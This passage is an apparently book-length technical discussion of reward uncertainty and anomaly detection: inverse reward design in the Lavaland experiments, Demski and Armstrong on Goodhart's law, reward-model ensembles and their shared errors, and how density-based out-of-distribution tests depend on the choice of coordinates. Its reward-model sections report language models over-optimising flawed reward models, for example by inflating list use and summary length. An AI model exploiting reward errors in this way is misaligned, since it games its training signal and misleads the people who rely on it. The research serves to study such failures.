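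Calculating Z(w) exactly is usually infeasible, because it requires solving a planning problem for every reward function Alice could have written. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. One samples a limited number of alternative reward functions. The other replaces Z(w) with a sum over possible paths, which amounts to assuming that Alice gave β demonstrations of the behaviour her reward function produces.

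Since maximising the average reward would ignore this uncertainty, the robot plans for the worst case. It draws several candidate sets of weights from the posterior, scores each path by its lowest reward under any of them, and picks the path with the highest score. One version takes the minimum over the whole path. Another takes it separately at each step, so the worst case can come from different weights at different steps.

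In a preliminary comparison, taking the minimum at each step was much more reliable than taking one minimum for the whole path. The researchers suspected that this was due to sampling, since with one minimum for the whole path, a single set of sampled weights has to give a pessimistic value to every kind of terrain at once.

### The Lavaland experiments

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method on grid maps they call Lavaland. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps were 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. The researchers recorded how often the robot entered a lava cell.

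In the easier conditions, the robot had a ready-made feature for each type of terrain, including lava. One of these conditions tested side effects, as in Alice's story. Another gave the robot two sensors that agreed throughout training, but in the test, lava registered as grass on one sensor and as the target on the other. A literal robot could head for the lava. A robot using inverse reward design had no reason to trust one sensor over the other, so it went to a target that registered as one on both. In both conditions, it avoided the unfamiliar cells much more reliably than the literal robot.

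The harder conditions replaced the terrain features with 50 numbers for each cell, drawn from a normal distribution that depended on the cell's terrain. No feature was designed to detect lava. Alice's intended rewards were 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. In one condition, the researchers fitted a linear reward function to the raw numbers from 1,000 examples of the three known terrains. The robot still avoided lava, with results close to those in the easier conditions.

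The average readings of three terrains can determine at most three combinations of the 50 weights. If lava's readings are not a linear combination of those averages, plausible reward functions will disagree about lava even though none of them has a term for it. The caution therefore depends on the dangerous terrain producing different sensor readings from the other three.

In the other hard condition, a classifier first labelled each cell as dirt, grass or target, and the reward function used the labels. All the methods did much worse. The literal robot had a fair chance of finding at least one lava cell labelled as a target. Inverse reward design also suffered because the robot reasoned about Alice's intentions using labels the classifier had already assigned. Turning raw numbers into labels is at least partly a coarse-graining, and it can remove the difference that would have made the robot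 unsure.

### Rewards need a reference point

In an appendix, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that worst-case planning has a problem: it depends on where the features have their zero. Suppose an agent has two actions, the first with a feature value of 3 and the second with a value of 1, and thinks the weight on the feature is either −1 or 2. Subtracting 3 from both feature values changes nothing about the actions, but it switches the planner's choice from the second action to the first.

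| Feature values (first action, second action) | Worst score of first action | Worst score of second action | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 1 | −3 | −1 | Second |
| 0 and −2 | 0 | −4 | First |

The subtraction adds 3 to every score under the weight −1 and takes 6 from every score under the weight 2. The two actions rank the same as before under each hypothesis, but a worst-case planner also compares scores between hypotheses, and the subtraction changes that comparison. An averaging agent's choice stays the same, because at even odds its average weight is 0.5 and the first action leads by one point in both encodings.

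The ventilation example avoided this problem only because the reward was w(x − 1), which fixed the normal state at zero. Suppose the designer had written wx instead, with w equal to −1 or 1. With the rate as the feature, the worst scores are −1 in the normal state, −5 at A and −0.2 at B, so the worst-case program would move from the normal state to B, where the air is stale, and stay there. With residence time as the feature, it would move to A and stay there.

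Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that the agent has to compare each reward with a reference reward under the same hypothesis. They tried three reference points. The first was the initial state, whose features they set to zero, so that a very uncertain agent tends to stay where it is. The second was the average feature totals from training, which makes an uncertain agent try to reproduce what it would have done there. The third subtracts the logarithm of a total over all possible paths from the reward under each hypothesis, which roughly corrects for how much reward is available in the environment under that hypothesis.

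The training totals worked best. The researchers attributed this to the similarity between the training and test maps, since the robot could usually find a path on the test maps much like those available in training. They expected the right choice of reference point to vary with the situation. All three reference points cancel a constant shift in the features, but using the initial state or the training totals also assumes something about what is normal. A robot that uses the initial state judges safety against the world as it found it, while one that uses the training totals judges safety against the cases the designer tested. The reward functions don't specify which standard to use, and the robot's caution depends on that choice.

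### States on which all the hypotheses agree

The spread of reward can also be zero because the program's features omit something the family may care about. If none of the ventilation program's features depends on noise, every reward function it considers gives a quiet house and a deafening one the same reward. The spread is then zero, just as it would be if the program had conclusive evidence that the family didn't mind noise. Worst-case planning doesn't help, just as it didn't help the heating program without hypothesis A.

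Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit that their method can't be expected to work unless the prior includes a reasonable approximation to the true reward. They give the example of encoding terrain as amounts of red, green and blue. No weighted sum of those amounts is likely to represent the true reward well.

On their maps, the target is yellow, grass is green and lava is red. Suppose these are pure colours, with yellow as (1, 1, 0), green as (0, 1, 0) and red as (1, 0, 0). Since yellow equals red plus green, any reward that is a weighted sum of the colour values must make the target worth as much as lava plus grass. A robot that knew the target was worth 1 and grass was worth −0.2 would conclude that lava is worth 1.2. All its remaining hypotheses would give lava this value, so the spread would be zero, and even the most pessimistic planner would prefer lava to the target.

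A robot with very broad uncertainty makes the opposite mistake and avoids everything new, even a giant pot of gold, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note. They expected that using the posterior to ask the designer further questions would work better than using it only for risk aversion.

### Demski's objections and Armstrong's replies

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good guide once someone optimises it. Stuart Armstrong, whose widget factory example appeared earlier, has argued that an AI system could avoid this problem if it properly represented all its uncertainty about what people want. Abram Demski disputes this in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019).

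Demski begins with the intuition that if a roughly correct objective is unsafe to optimise hard, a weighted average of such objectives should be unsafe too, because it is also a roughly correct objective. The average may be a better approximation and so withstand more optimisation before it fails. An agent maximising it has only a weak reason to hedge, and will still do something terrible by one objective if that brings a moderate gain on many others.

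In an example from the discussion below the essay, an AI system gives even odds to two objectives, one that counts paperclips and one that counts staples. It can turn a gram of wire into one paperclip, one staple, or 0.4 of an object that serves as both. Making only paperclips scores 0.5 on average and making combined objects scores 0.4, so the system serves one objective and risks scoring zero if the other is correct. If a gram yielded 0.6 combined objects, the system would make those and satisfy both objectives. Uncertainty about the objective therefore doesn't guarantee that an agent that maximizes its average score will hedge, because that also depends on the technology available.

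On Demski's first analysis, the true objective needs a probability above one half to be guaranteed any consideration. Suppose all rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the true objective has probability 0.4. A plan worth 0 under the true objective and 1 under the others averages 0.6. A plan worth 1 under the true objective and 0.3 under the others averages 0.58. The agent therefore picks the first plan and gives up everything people care about. Demski thinks the real situation would usually be less bad, since hypotheses that fit the same evidence about people should overlap a good deal.

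Demski's other main objection is that the true objective may not be among the hypotheses, or may not exist as a single function. Guarantees for Bayesian learning often assume that one of the hypotheses is correct, which is called realizability. Without it, the agent's beliefs may never settle, however much evidence it gets. Demski sees more promise in calibration, where the agent checks its estimates against results and corrects any consistent error. But an agent can only calibrate on cases it meets often, so calibration gives little protection in rare, extreme cases.

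Armstrong accepts that the argument depends on realizability. He therefore defines the desired objective as the output of a specified procedure for working out human preferences, so that the right objective is in the set by definition, provided the set is large enough. He also argues that the agent doesn't have to foresee every problem, but it needs preferences that let it recognise a problem when one comes up.

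Armstrong says that the one-half probability threshold holds only if the true objective is roughly linear in resources. If the objective falls steeply when some key variable is lost, the agent will protect that variable. If the first plan in the example above were worth −100 by the true objective instead of 0, its average would drop to −39.4 and the agent would choose the second plan. Armstrong suggests building in this steep fall by assuming that the best objective behaves like a smoothed minimum of several features, so that a lot of one can't make up for having none of another.

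That assumption would produce a lot of caution, and it seems a fair description of many human values. It also makes the result depend again on how the features are chosen and measured. A minimum over the listed features protects only those features, and the steepness of a loss has to be measured in units comparable with gains on other objectives. Demski was unsure about assumptions about resources and preferred to look for assumptions about how the hypotheses are learned. The two agreed that extra information of this kind reduces the problem, but left open whether it can remove it.

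Worst-case planning answers Demski's first objection better than the second. It judges a plan by its worst result under any objective rather than by a weighted average, so even an improbable objective can rule out a plan. If the objectives are sampled from a posterior, though, only those in the sample can do this. An objective with a probability of 0.01 has a 63% chance of appearing among 100 samples, and one outside the hypothesis space never appears.

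*AISC team report* (2023) discusses Demski's essay and shows that an agent with ideal beliefs about its errors would escape the optimizer's curse. In one of its examples, each action's estimated value has a random error, whose typical size varies between actions. For low and moderate estimates, a higher estimate means a higher true value on average, but for very high estimates the expected true value falls back towards the overall average. This is because very high estimates mostly come from actions with large errors. An agent that knew this would distrust plans with very high estimates without measuring the distance between any two states.

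But the report points out that an agent with estimated beliefs is still maximising an approximation of what it should maximise, so Goodhart's law applies again, this time to the beliefs. Adding beliefs about how good those beliefs are moves the problem up another level.

### Disagreement among reward models

Developers of language models face a practical version of these problems. They often use people's choices between pairs of answers to train a reward model, a neural network that scores answers. They then train the language model to produce answers with high scores. Some developers train several reward models, called an ensemble, and estimate uncertainty from how much their scores differ.

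In an early and thorough test, *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues pretrained five copies of a language model at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed between copies. They fine-tuned each copy five times as a reward model, giving 25 reward models for each size and task. The 25 were almost equally accurate on familiar data. For summaries of online posts, the largest models' accuracy averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points. But when two models with different pretraining seeds each picked the best of 16 summaries, they picked different ones more than half the time. Models that shared their pretraining agreed more often and tended to overrate the same summaries.

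Ensembles of reward models selected better summaries than a single reward model, especially when the ensemble was more varied. A bigger reward model rated the summaries selected by a single large reward model above the original system's 85.3% of the time. This rose to 87.3% for an ensemble whose members shared their pretraining and to 90% for one whose members were pretrained separately.

However, Eisenstein and colleagues also found five flaws that no ensemble prevented. The share of an assistant's answers that contained lists rose to about 50%, against about 8% in the preference data. Summaries trained for quality doubled in length and copied more of the original. Summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers. All the reward models in the ensemble gave these changes higher scores, so their scores hardly differed. The researchers explain that training moves the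 language model into regions where every reward model extrapolates wrongly in the same direction. Ensembles tend to underestimate uncertainty far from their training data, where a cautious system most needs accurate estimates of it.

Separate random seeds don't produce very different priors, and some of what reward models share comes from the model they start from. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) had ten leading reward models score single-word answers to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. Reward models that started from Meta's Llama favoured words about achievement and freedom, while those that started from Google's Gemma favoured words about love and relationships. The difference also appeared in pairs of reward models that the researchers trained on identical preference data.

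More data narrowed the gap, and with around 100,000 comparisons it largely disappeared in these runs. But reward models that started from Alibaba's Qwen still differed from both of the others at that point. So pretraining works much like an implicit prior over objectives. An ensemble from one model family would probably share that family's leanings and show little disagreement about them.

Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that disagreement among judges can't reveal an error they all share. Each judge's score is the true quality of an answer plus an error. If the true quality rises by any amount and every judge's error falls by the same amount, all the scores stay the same. The scores can therefore be identical for a good answer and for a bad one that every judge overrates by the same amount. Telling them apart requires outside evidence about quality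 or an extra assumption.

Their formulas also show that agreement among judges can be misleading. With J judges whose errors have variance 1 and average correlation ρ, the variance of the average error is 1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J, and the expected disagreement is (1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J. For five judges with independent errors, the variance is 0.2 and the disagreement is 0.8. If the correlation is 0.9, the variance rises to 0.92 and the disagreement falls to 0.08. The correlated panel therefore shows a tenth of the disagreement, even though its average has more than four times the error variance.

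Afrin and Shihab also used five real reward models to choose the best of 32 answers to school mathematics problems. The ensemble chose slightly better answers than single models and overestimated their quality less. But neither taking the lowest score nor penalising disagreement measurably improved on the plain average. The model that wrote the answers was very small and solved only 3% of the problems, so the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit.

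### The zero and the unit of a learned reward

The reference-point problem from *Inverse Reward Design* also affects reward models. People's choices between two answers depend on the difference in reward, so adding a constant to all the rewards for a given question fits the data equally well. Eisenstein and colleagues call the minimum and median of an ensemble "meaningless" if its members have different constants. They add a training term that pulls the rewards in each pair towards a total of zero. *RewardUQ* (2026), which compares methods for measuring reward uncertainty, calls this kind of centring a crucial and often overlooked step, because without it the arbitrary constants can inflate the apparent uncertainty. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) instead sets the average reward of the answers in the data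 to zero before taking a worst case.

Choices leave the unit of reward open as well if the reward model also estimates a spread. In a common version, an answer's value to people has a normal distribution with mean r and standard deviation s, and the probability that people prefer answer 1 to answer 2 depends only on

(r₁ − r₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²).

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that multiplying every r and every s by the same positive number leaves this unchanged. Here s mainly reflects disagreement between people, but a designer can use it for caution, for instance by scoring each answer as r − s².

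Suppose one answer has r = 2 and s = 1, and another has r = 1 and s = 0.5. Their cautious scores, r − s², are 1 and 0.75, so the first ranks higher. If we double all four numbers, the scores become 0 and 1, and the second ranks higher. We couldn't tell which version is right from any amount of data on people's choices. Subtracting s instead of s² would avoid this particular reversal, because both terms would then scale together.

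Fang and colleagues solve the problem by also collecting labels, for some answers, for whether the quality is above each of two fixed thresholds. If an answer has an 84% chance of exceeding a threshold at 0 and a 50% chance of exceeding one at 1, its mean must be 1 and its standard deviation about 1. Two thresholds are enough to determine both functions, and the method improved results on four datasets in which people's preferences diverge. Like the reference points for the lava robot, the thresholds tie the reward to something outside the comparisons.

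### How pessimistic to be, and about what

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that several rules for combining uncertain rewards are cases of a single formula. They replace the reward r with

−β log E[e^(−r/β)],

where E is the average over the agent's beliefs about r, and a smaller β means more pessimism. As β grows without limit, the formula approaches the ordinary average. As β approaches zero, it approaches the worst case. If the beliefs have a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², it equals μ − σ²/2β exactly.

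The two hypotheses are equally likely and assign −15 and +15 to the heating program at 35 degrees. The formula gives −1.1 with β = 100 and −14.3 with β = 1. With β = 1, the variance rule would give −112.5, far below the value under either hypothesis. Hahami and colleagues warn about this effect in small ensembles whose members split into two groups.

Given a set of beliefs, the formula determines how a designer should trade off pessimism against average reward. It gives no guidance on where those beliefs should come from, and Hahami and colleagues say the result is only as informative as the distribution that goes into it. If a state's score is 10 points too high under every hypothesis, the formula's score for that state is also 10 points too high, whatever the value of β.

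Much of the recent work therefore tries to improve uncertainty estimates. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) trains the reward model to output a mean and a spread. During training, the spread shrinks when the model predicts a preference correctly and grows when it predicts one wrongly. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) has the model output an interval and uses held-out data to adjust the width, so that the interval contains the right value as often as it should. Such guarantees normally depend on new cases resembling the held-out ones, but training the language model produces answers that don't, which is Demski's point about calibration.

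*RewardUQ* compares four common methods and finds that none is best overall. The size and earlier training of the underlying language model mattered most. Methods that only add a small component to a fixed language model did much better when that model had already been trained to judge answers.

One of the four methods computes uncertainty from the language model's embedding of each answer, which is a list of numbers z. The reward is a weighted sum of these numbers, and its uncertainty is √(zᵀH⁻¹z), where H adds up how the answers in each training pair differed, plus a constant from the prior. Suppose the embedding has two numbers, the prior's constant is 1, and the data consist of 99 pairs that differed by one unit in the first number and not at all in the second. The uncertainty is then 0.1 for each unit of the first number and 1 for each unit of the second. Two answers with the same embedding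 get the same uncertainty, however different they are. So if the language model didn't learn to represent a danger in its earlier training, that danger can't affect the uncertainty.

Distance in the embedding and disagreement within an ensemble may pick out different answers. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) trained a language model at three levels of conservatism, meaning how strongly the training held it to its original behaviour. They measured how far each answer's embedding was from the average embedding in the reward models' training data, and how much three reward models disagreed about the answer. The most conservative version's answers were closest to that average, but the reward models disagreed about them most. This is weak evidence that the two measures generally conflict, because three conditions fall into a given order by chance one time in six. If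 the measures do conflict, a system that avoided distant answers and one that avoided disputed answers would be cautious about different things.

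## Low probability density as a test for unusual states

An agent could measure how unusual a state is compared with its past experience, instead of how unsure it is about the state's value. Because complete states never recur, researchers usually fit a smooth probability distribution to past data and calculate the density at the new state. Density is probability per unit of a variable, such as probability per degree for a temperature. A state that has never occurred can still have a high density if nearby states have been common.

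Testing for low probability density does not need a list of dangers or a prior over objectives. If the test gave the same result however the world was described, an agent could use it to recognise unfamiliar states without anyone telling it which features matter.

### Density scoring and typical sets

The simplest version of this test is density scoring. The designer chooses a density threshold, for example one that 90% of past cases exceed, and the program treats any state below it as an outlier and all others as inliers.

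With many variables, the state with the highest density may be one that never occurs. Suppose a record contains the logarithm of the ventilation rate in each of 100 houses, and these values are independent and follow a standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). The densest possible record is the one where every value is exactly 0. But the squares of 100 such values add up to about 100, so real records lie at a distance of about 10 from that point. The density there is lower by a factor of e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹. Real records still lie there because the region at that distance has far more volume than the region near the centre. If all 100 values were 0, an engineer would suspect a software fault, but density scoring would rate the record as the most normal one possible.

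Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, proposed a test that would catch this. It accepts a state x only if

|−log p(x) − H| ≤ ε,

where p is the density, H is the average of −log p over the distribution (its entropy) and ε is a tolerance. The states that pass form the typical set. The test rejects states whose density is too high as well as those whose density is too low. For a batch of states, it uses the batch's average of −log p. The researchers estimated H from the training data and set ε by repeatedly resampling data they had held back.

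### The change-of-variables formula

Both tests start from the density, which depends on the coordinates. Suppose we replace a variable x with z = f(x), where f is smooth and invertible. The probability of landing in a narrow interval around x stays the same, but the interval's width changes by a factor of |f′(x)|. The density must change by the inverse of that factor:

p_Z(f(x)) = p_X(x) / |f′(x)|.

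With several variables, the absolute value of the Jacobian determinant replaces |f′(x)|. It is the factor by which f multiplies a small volume around x.

Suppose the logarithm of the family's ventilation rate has followed a standard normal distribution over the years. The rate is 5 air changes per hour in state A and 0.2 in state B. Residence time is 1/x, where x is the rate, and its slope has size 1/25 at A and 25 at B. Switching from rate to residence time therefore multiplies the density at A by 25 and divides the density at B by 25.

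| Variable | Density at the normal rate of 1 | Density at A | Density at B | Rates accepted if the program rejects 10% of days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate | 0.399 | 0.022 | 0.546 | 0.04 to 3.6 |
| Residence time | 0.399 | 0.546 | 0.022 | 0.28 to 26.7 |
| Logarithm of the rate | 0.399 | 0.109 | 0.109 | 0.19 to 5.2 |

A program that rejects the 10% of days with the lowest density would reject A if it used the rate, B if it used residence time and neither if it used the logarithm. These results match the earlier ones based on distance from normal, even though the program now has complete and correct information about how often each rate occurs.

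The typical-set test, which compares a state's −log p with its average, also depends on the choice of variable. The average is about 1.42 for all three variables. With rate, −log p differs from this average by 2.40 for A and 0.81 for B. With residence time, it differs by 0.81 for A and 2.40 for B, and with the logarithm it differs by 0.80 for both.

The effect is worse if the program uses density to choose states and not just to reject them. When the state is described by rate, the density is higher at B than at the normal state and peaks at a rate of about 0.37. A program that steered towards the highest density would therefore leave the family with stale air. When the state is described by residence time, the density peaks at a rate of about 2.7, so the same program would raise the airflow and the heating bill. It would leave the rate at 1 only if the state were described by the logarithm.

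Density scoring does have one advantage over plain distance. A change of units, or any other affine change, multiplies every density by the same number, so the ranking of states doesn't change. Switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit therefore can't affect which states the program rejects, though a non-affine change can.

The problem arises in particle physics, where many proposed searches for new particles at the Large Hadron Collider pick out the collisions with the lowest probability density. In *Anomaly Detection under Coordinate Transformations*, Kasieczka, Mastandrea and colleagues (2022) described simulated collisions by the masses of their two main jets, which are sprays of particles. They estimated the density once with the masses and once with their logarithms, which physicists often take as a routine step because the masses cover such a wide range. Each time, they selected the 1%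 most anomalous collisions. The two selections agreed on only about 20% of collisions.

Unlike a density, the probability of an event is the same in every description. A rate of 5 or more has a probability of 5.4%, and so does the equivalent residence time of 0.2 hours or less. But someone had to choose that event as the measure of how unusual A is. They could instead have chosen a rate between 4.9 and 5.1, with a probability of 0.4%, or a rate at least five times higher or lower than normal, with a probability of about 11%. The choice is harder with several variables, because states then have no natural order that determines which are "at least as extreme" as A.

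### How far a redescription can change the verdict

An engineer might really use the redescriptions in these examples. In *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, Le Lan and Dinh (2021) asked what happens if any continuous invertible redescription is allowed. They assumed that the density is known exactly, so too little data or a poor model could not cause any of the problems. They also assumed that the density is positive everywhere in a convex region.

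Their first result is that every such distribution becomes uniform under some redescription. With one variable, we replace each value with its percentile. The ventilation rate becomes a number between 0 and 1, with A at 0.946 and B at 0.054, and intervals of equal length are equally likely. With more variables, we replace the first with its percentile, the second with its percentile among cases that share the same first value, and so on. The density is then 1 everywhere, so density scoring gives every state the same score. Every state also passes the typical-set test, because −log p and H are both 0.

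Proposition 1 goes further. Let s be any continuous function that assigns each state a score and never falls below some fixed positive number. Then some continuous invertible redescription makes the density at every state equal to its score. The construction changes only the last of the D coordinates, replacing x_D with

z_D = ∫₀^{x_D} p(x₁, …, x_{D−1}, t) / s(x₁, …, x_{D−1}, t) dt.

This stretches the space along the last coordinate by a factor of p/s at each point. By the change-of-variables formula, the new density is p/(p/s) = s. The scores don't have to add up to anything in particular, because the stretching also changes the size of the region.

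For example, we can start from the ventilation percentiles and stretch the middle tenth of the range, from 0.45 to 0.55, to ten times its length. The density there falls to 0.1 and remains 1 everywhere else. A program that rejects the 10% of days with the lowest density now rejects exactly the most ordinary days, with rates between about 0.88 and 1.13, and accepts a rate of 50. The typical-set test also rates those ordinary days as the least typical. Le Lan and Dinh describe the same trick for any number of variables: give a group of true inliers a score of 0.1 and everything else a score of 1. (The jump between the two scores needs slight smoothing to satisfy the proposition.)

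Requiring the data to keep a standard distribution, such as the standard normal that many systems' learned features are meant to follow, doesn't fix which states have low density. Proposition 2 shows that, with two or more variables, for any two states in the interior of the region, some continuous invertible redescription swaps their densities and leaves the overall distribution unchanged.

The proof first makes the distribution uniform, which turns the region into a cube. It then stretches the cube at right angles to the line joining the two states, until a ball centred on their midpoint and containing both of them fits inside. Next it twists the ball. Points as far from the centre as the two states make half a turn, so the two states change places. Points further out turn less, and points on the surface don't move. Because the twist doesn't change any volumes, the distribution inside the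 ball is still uniform. Undoing the stretch and the first step restores the original distribution but leaves the two states swapped.

Suppose the ventilation program describes the house by the logarithm of the airflow and a standardised temperature, both standard normal and independent. The normal state (0, 0) has a density of 0.16 and the state (3, 3) has a density of about 0.00002. In some other description, a plot of the past data has the same bell shape, but the state originally described as (3, 3) is at the peak and the normal state is far out in the tail. So an engineer who checks that a system's features have the intended distribution still doesn't know which states are in the middle of it.

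With a single variable, the only continuous redescriptions that preserve the distribution are the one that changes nothing and the one that reverses the order of the percentiles. The reversal is enough to swap A and B, because it turns the logarithm of the rate into the logarithm of the residence time.

### White pixels among black ones

An artificial image in the same paper shows the test failing under an everyday description of colour. Computers usually store a colour as amounts of red, green and blue, each measured here from 0 to 256. Le Lan and Dinh generated 15,625 pixels, almost all of them shades of black spread evenly over a cube of colours with sides of length 10. About one in a thousand was white and one in ten thousand was a particular dark grey, each from its own cube with sides of length 1.

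White stands out in the resulting image, and most people would call the white pixels the anomalies. But white is a thousand times rarer than black and occupies a thousandth of the volume, so the two have the same density, about 0.001. The dark grey has a density of 0.0001. Density scoring and the typical-set test therefore accept the white pixels and reject only the grey ones, which are hard to see against the black. (The paper prints white's share as 1001⁻³, but the equal densities it reports require 1/1001.)

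If the test makes a mistake, it is in accepting white, not in rejecting grey, since grey pixels are rarer than white ones. Each narrow range of black is as rare as white. White looks exceptional only because people see all the blacks as one colour, and the density contains no information about which colours belong together.

### Should a detector ignore redescription?

Le Lan and Dinh treat these results as a problem because they accept the principle that a detector with unlimited data and computing capacity should give the same results under any continuous invertible redescription. They argue by analogy with classification. Whether a photograph shows a cat depends on what was in front of the camera, so a perfect classifier should give the same answer for any file format that preserves the information. Likewise, whether a situation is anomalous should depend on the situation, not on how it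 was recorded.

According to TransferLab, which reviews machine-learning research, the ICLR conference rejected the paper mainly because its reviewers disagreed with the principle.

There is a good reason for an anomaly detector's results to depend on how the data are described. A classifier learns from labelled examples, and the labels still apply under a new description. An anomaly detector usually has no labels, so the description may be its only source of information about what matters. For example, an engineer who records the logarithm of the airflow has judged that doubling the rate and halving it are comparable changes. A detector that flagged the same states under every description would have to ignore that judgement.

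Proposition 2 shows that, with two or more variables, a detector that satisfies the principle and uses only the distribution of the data must put all interior states in the same class, which makes it useless. For any two interior states, some redescription swaps them without changing the distribution. The detector's input is then the same, so it must classify every position as before. But the principle also requires each state to keep its classification when it moves to the other's position. Both requirements can hold only if the two states had the same classification to begin with.

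A working detector therefore needs something besides the distribution. That could be a carefully chosen description, as the reviewers' position allows. Le Lan and Dinh prefer to state the extra knowledge openly, and they are right that few people justify the description they use. Parts of these descriptions come from choices made long ago for purposes other than helping a density model recognise anomalies. Manufacturers tuned the colour response of photographic film to the "Shirley card", a standard reference picture, and the makers of common image collections shrank the pictures to a small size.

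Choosing meaningful features doesn't settle which states count as unusual either, because the construction in Proposition 1 can work by rescaling a single axis, and the rescaled feature may be just as meaningful as the original. For example, the mass of a jet and the logarithm of that mass are both meaningful quantities.

Kasieczka and colleagues recommend trying several coordinate systems. A cautious program could do so and reject any state that looks unusual in at least one. In the ventilation system, a program that applied the 10% rule to all three variables would accept rates from 0.28 to 3.6. It would reject both A and B, along with about 20% of ordinary days. But the list of descriptions has to be short. If it included every continuous redescription, the program would reject every state, because every state looks rare under some description.

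### Categories in place of coordinates

Language models and digital sensors work with discrete symbols, which have probabilities rather than densities, so the change-of-variables formula does not apply. The choice of categories still affects which states count as unusual, just as the choice of coordinates does for densities.

Suppose the ventilation program rounds its rate readings to whole numbers. A then falls in category 5 (probability 2.2%) and B in category 0 (24%). If the program rounds the residence time to whole hours instead, the two probabilities swap. The choice of which quantity to round therefore determines which state looks more unusual, though people wouldn't usually think of rounding as an assumption about which states are dangerous.

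The same thing happens with text. If a house's log records an open window in a hundred different wordings, each wording is rare, though the event is common. Le Lan and Dinh mention several choices about how to represent text, such as how to split it into tokens (the pieces a language model processes), whether to merge different forms of a word, and which language to use. They regard methods based on the probabilities of categories as more honest than density scoring, because someone has to choose the categories deliberately.

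The most probable state can also be atypical. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 flips is all heads, but a real sequence nearly always has around 60 heads.

### Earlier failures and their explanations

Interest in these questions grew out of a surprising result in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018). The paper showed that density models trained on one collection of images could give higher densities to images of a different kind. For example, a model trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles gave higher densities to photographs of house numbers than to its own training images. The model failed at out-of-distribution detection, which is the task of recognizing inputs from a different source than the training data.

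Nalisnick and colleagues offered typical sets as the explanation. Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, observed that a region with very high density can contain hardly any probability if it is thin enough. They therefore also estimate how many directions data can vary in around an image, and accept the image only if both this number and the image's density are high. This test matched or beat the best results from comparable models. The test still depends on scale. In their illustration, a direction counts only if the distribution is wide along it, so stretching a narrow direction would make it count.

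In *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) attribute these failures to errors in the fitted models. In their view, a picture of a house number could never occur among pictures of animals and vehicles, so its true density under that distribution is zero. A density of zero remains zero in every description, and a perfect model would always separate the two kinds of image. Le Lan and Dinh reply that even slight random noise makes every image possible, so every density is positive. Their assumption is safer for a cautious agent, because the states that worry its designers are usually improbable but possible.

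Zhang and colleagues also prove that for any detector that scores single inputs, some different source of inputs produces the same distribution of scores, so the detector does no better than chance against that source. If a fault in the ventilation system turned every rate above 1 into its reciprocal, so that a rate of 3 became 1/3, the family would never get more than one air change an hour. But a program that scores days by the density of the logarithm would produce the same distribution of scores as before, because the bell curve is symmetric. A detector therefore needs some assumption about which kinds of unfamiliar input matter.

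### Detecting unfamiliar inputs in 2025 and 2026

Current detectors mostly ignore raw pixels and words. They use the features inside a large network that developers have already trained on a broad collection of images or text. A common score is the Mahalanobis distance. If z lists an input's features, μ is their average over familiar data and Σ is their covariance matrix, the squared distance is

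(z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ).

Scoring a state by its distance from the average, in standard deviations, is equivalent to density scoring with a bell curve fitted to the features, because the logarithm of a normal density falls in proportion to the squared distance. The ranking therefore stays the same after any affine change to the features, but not after a curved one. In the ventilation system, A is 1.55 standard deviations from the average rate and B is 0.67. Measured by residence time, A is 0.67 from the average and B is 1.55. Measured by the logarithm of the rate, both are 1.61.

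*Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) compares this score with a more elaborate one based on the local shape of the density. The comparison covered 59 combinations of network and task, across images and language. With small or older networks, which score did better depended on the data. With larger versions of two recent networks, DINOv3 for images and Qwen3 for text, both scores improved and the gap between them became negligible. In a hard test with two similar collections of small photographs, the elaborate score ranked an unfamiliar image as more unusual than a familiar one about 94% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

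These are good results for a method that needs no labels and no further training of the network. They also show that performance now depends much more on the features than on the formula applied to them. Both scores start from the same features, so their agreement isn't evidence that either is independent of the description.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) are more pessimistic in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. They trained a network to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The network didn't need features that separate dogs from cats to tell the three classes apart, so the dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with the cats'. The Mahalanobis distance ranked a dog as more unusual than a familiar image only 54% of the time.

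To find out how much of the error comes from the features, they trained a simple classifier on both familiar and unfamiliar examples, although a real detector wouldn't have the unfamiliar ones. Even with the largest network they tried, trained on images from across the internet, this classifier fell more than 5 percentage points short of a perfect score on a difficult pair of image collections. In several smaller networks, keeping only the most useful combinations of features improved detection with the Mahalanobis score by more than 10 points on average. But the best combinations for one kind of unfamiliar image made detection worse for others, so choosing them would require knowing in advance which kind would appear.

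Better density models don't solve this. Li and colleagues fitted bell curves to a network's features, then deliberately made the fit worse by moving the covariances towards a standard round shape. Detection improved steadily as the fit got worse. We should expect this if the best-fitting density in a given set of coordinates has no special connection with the inputs someone wants to catch.

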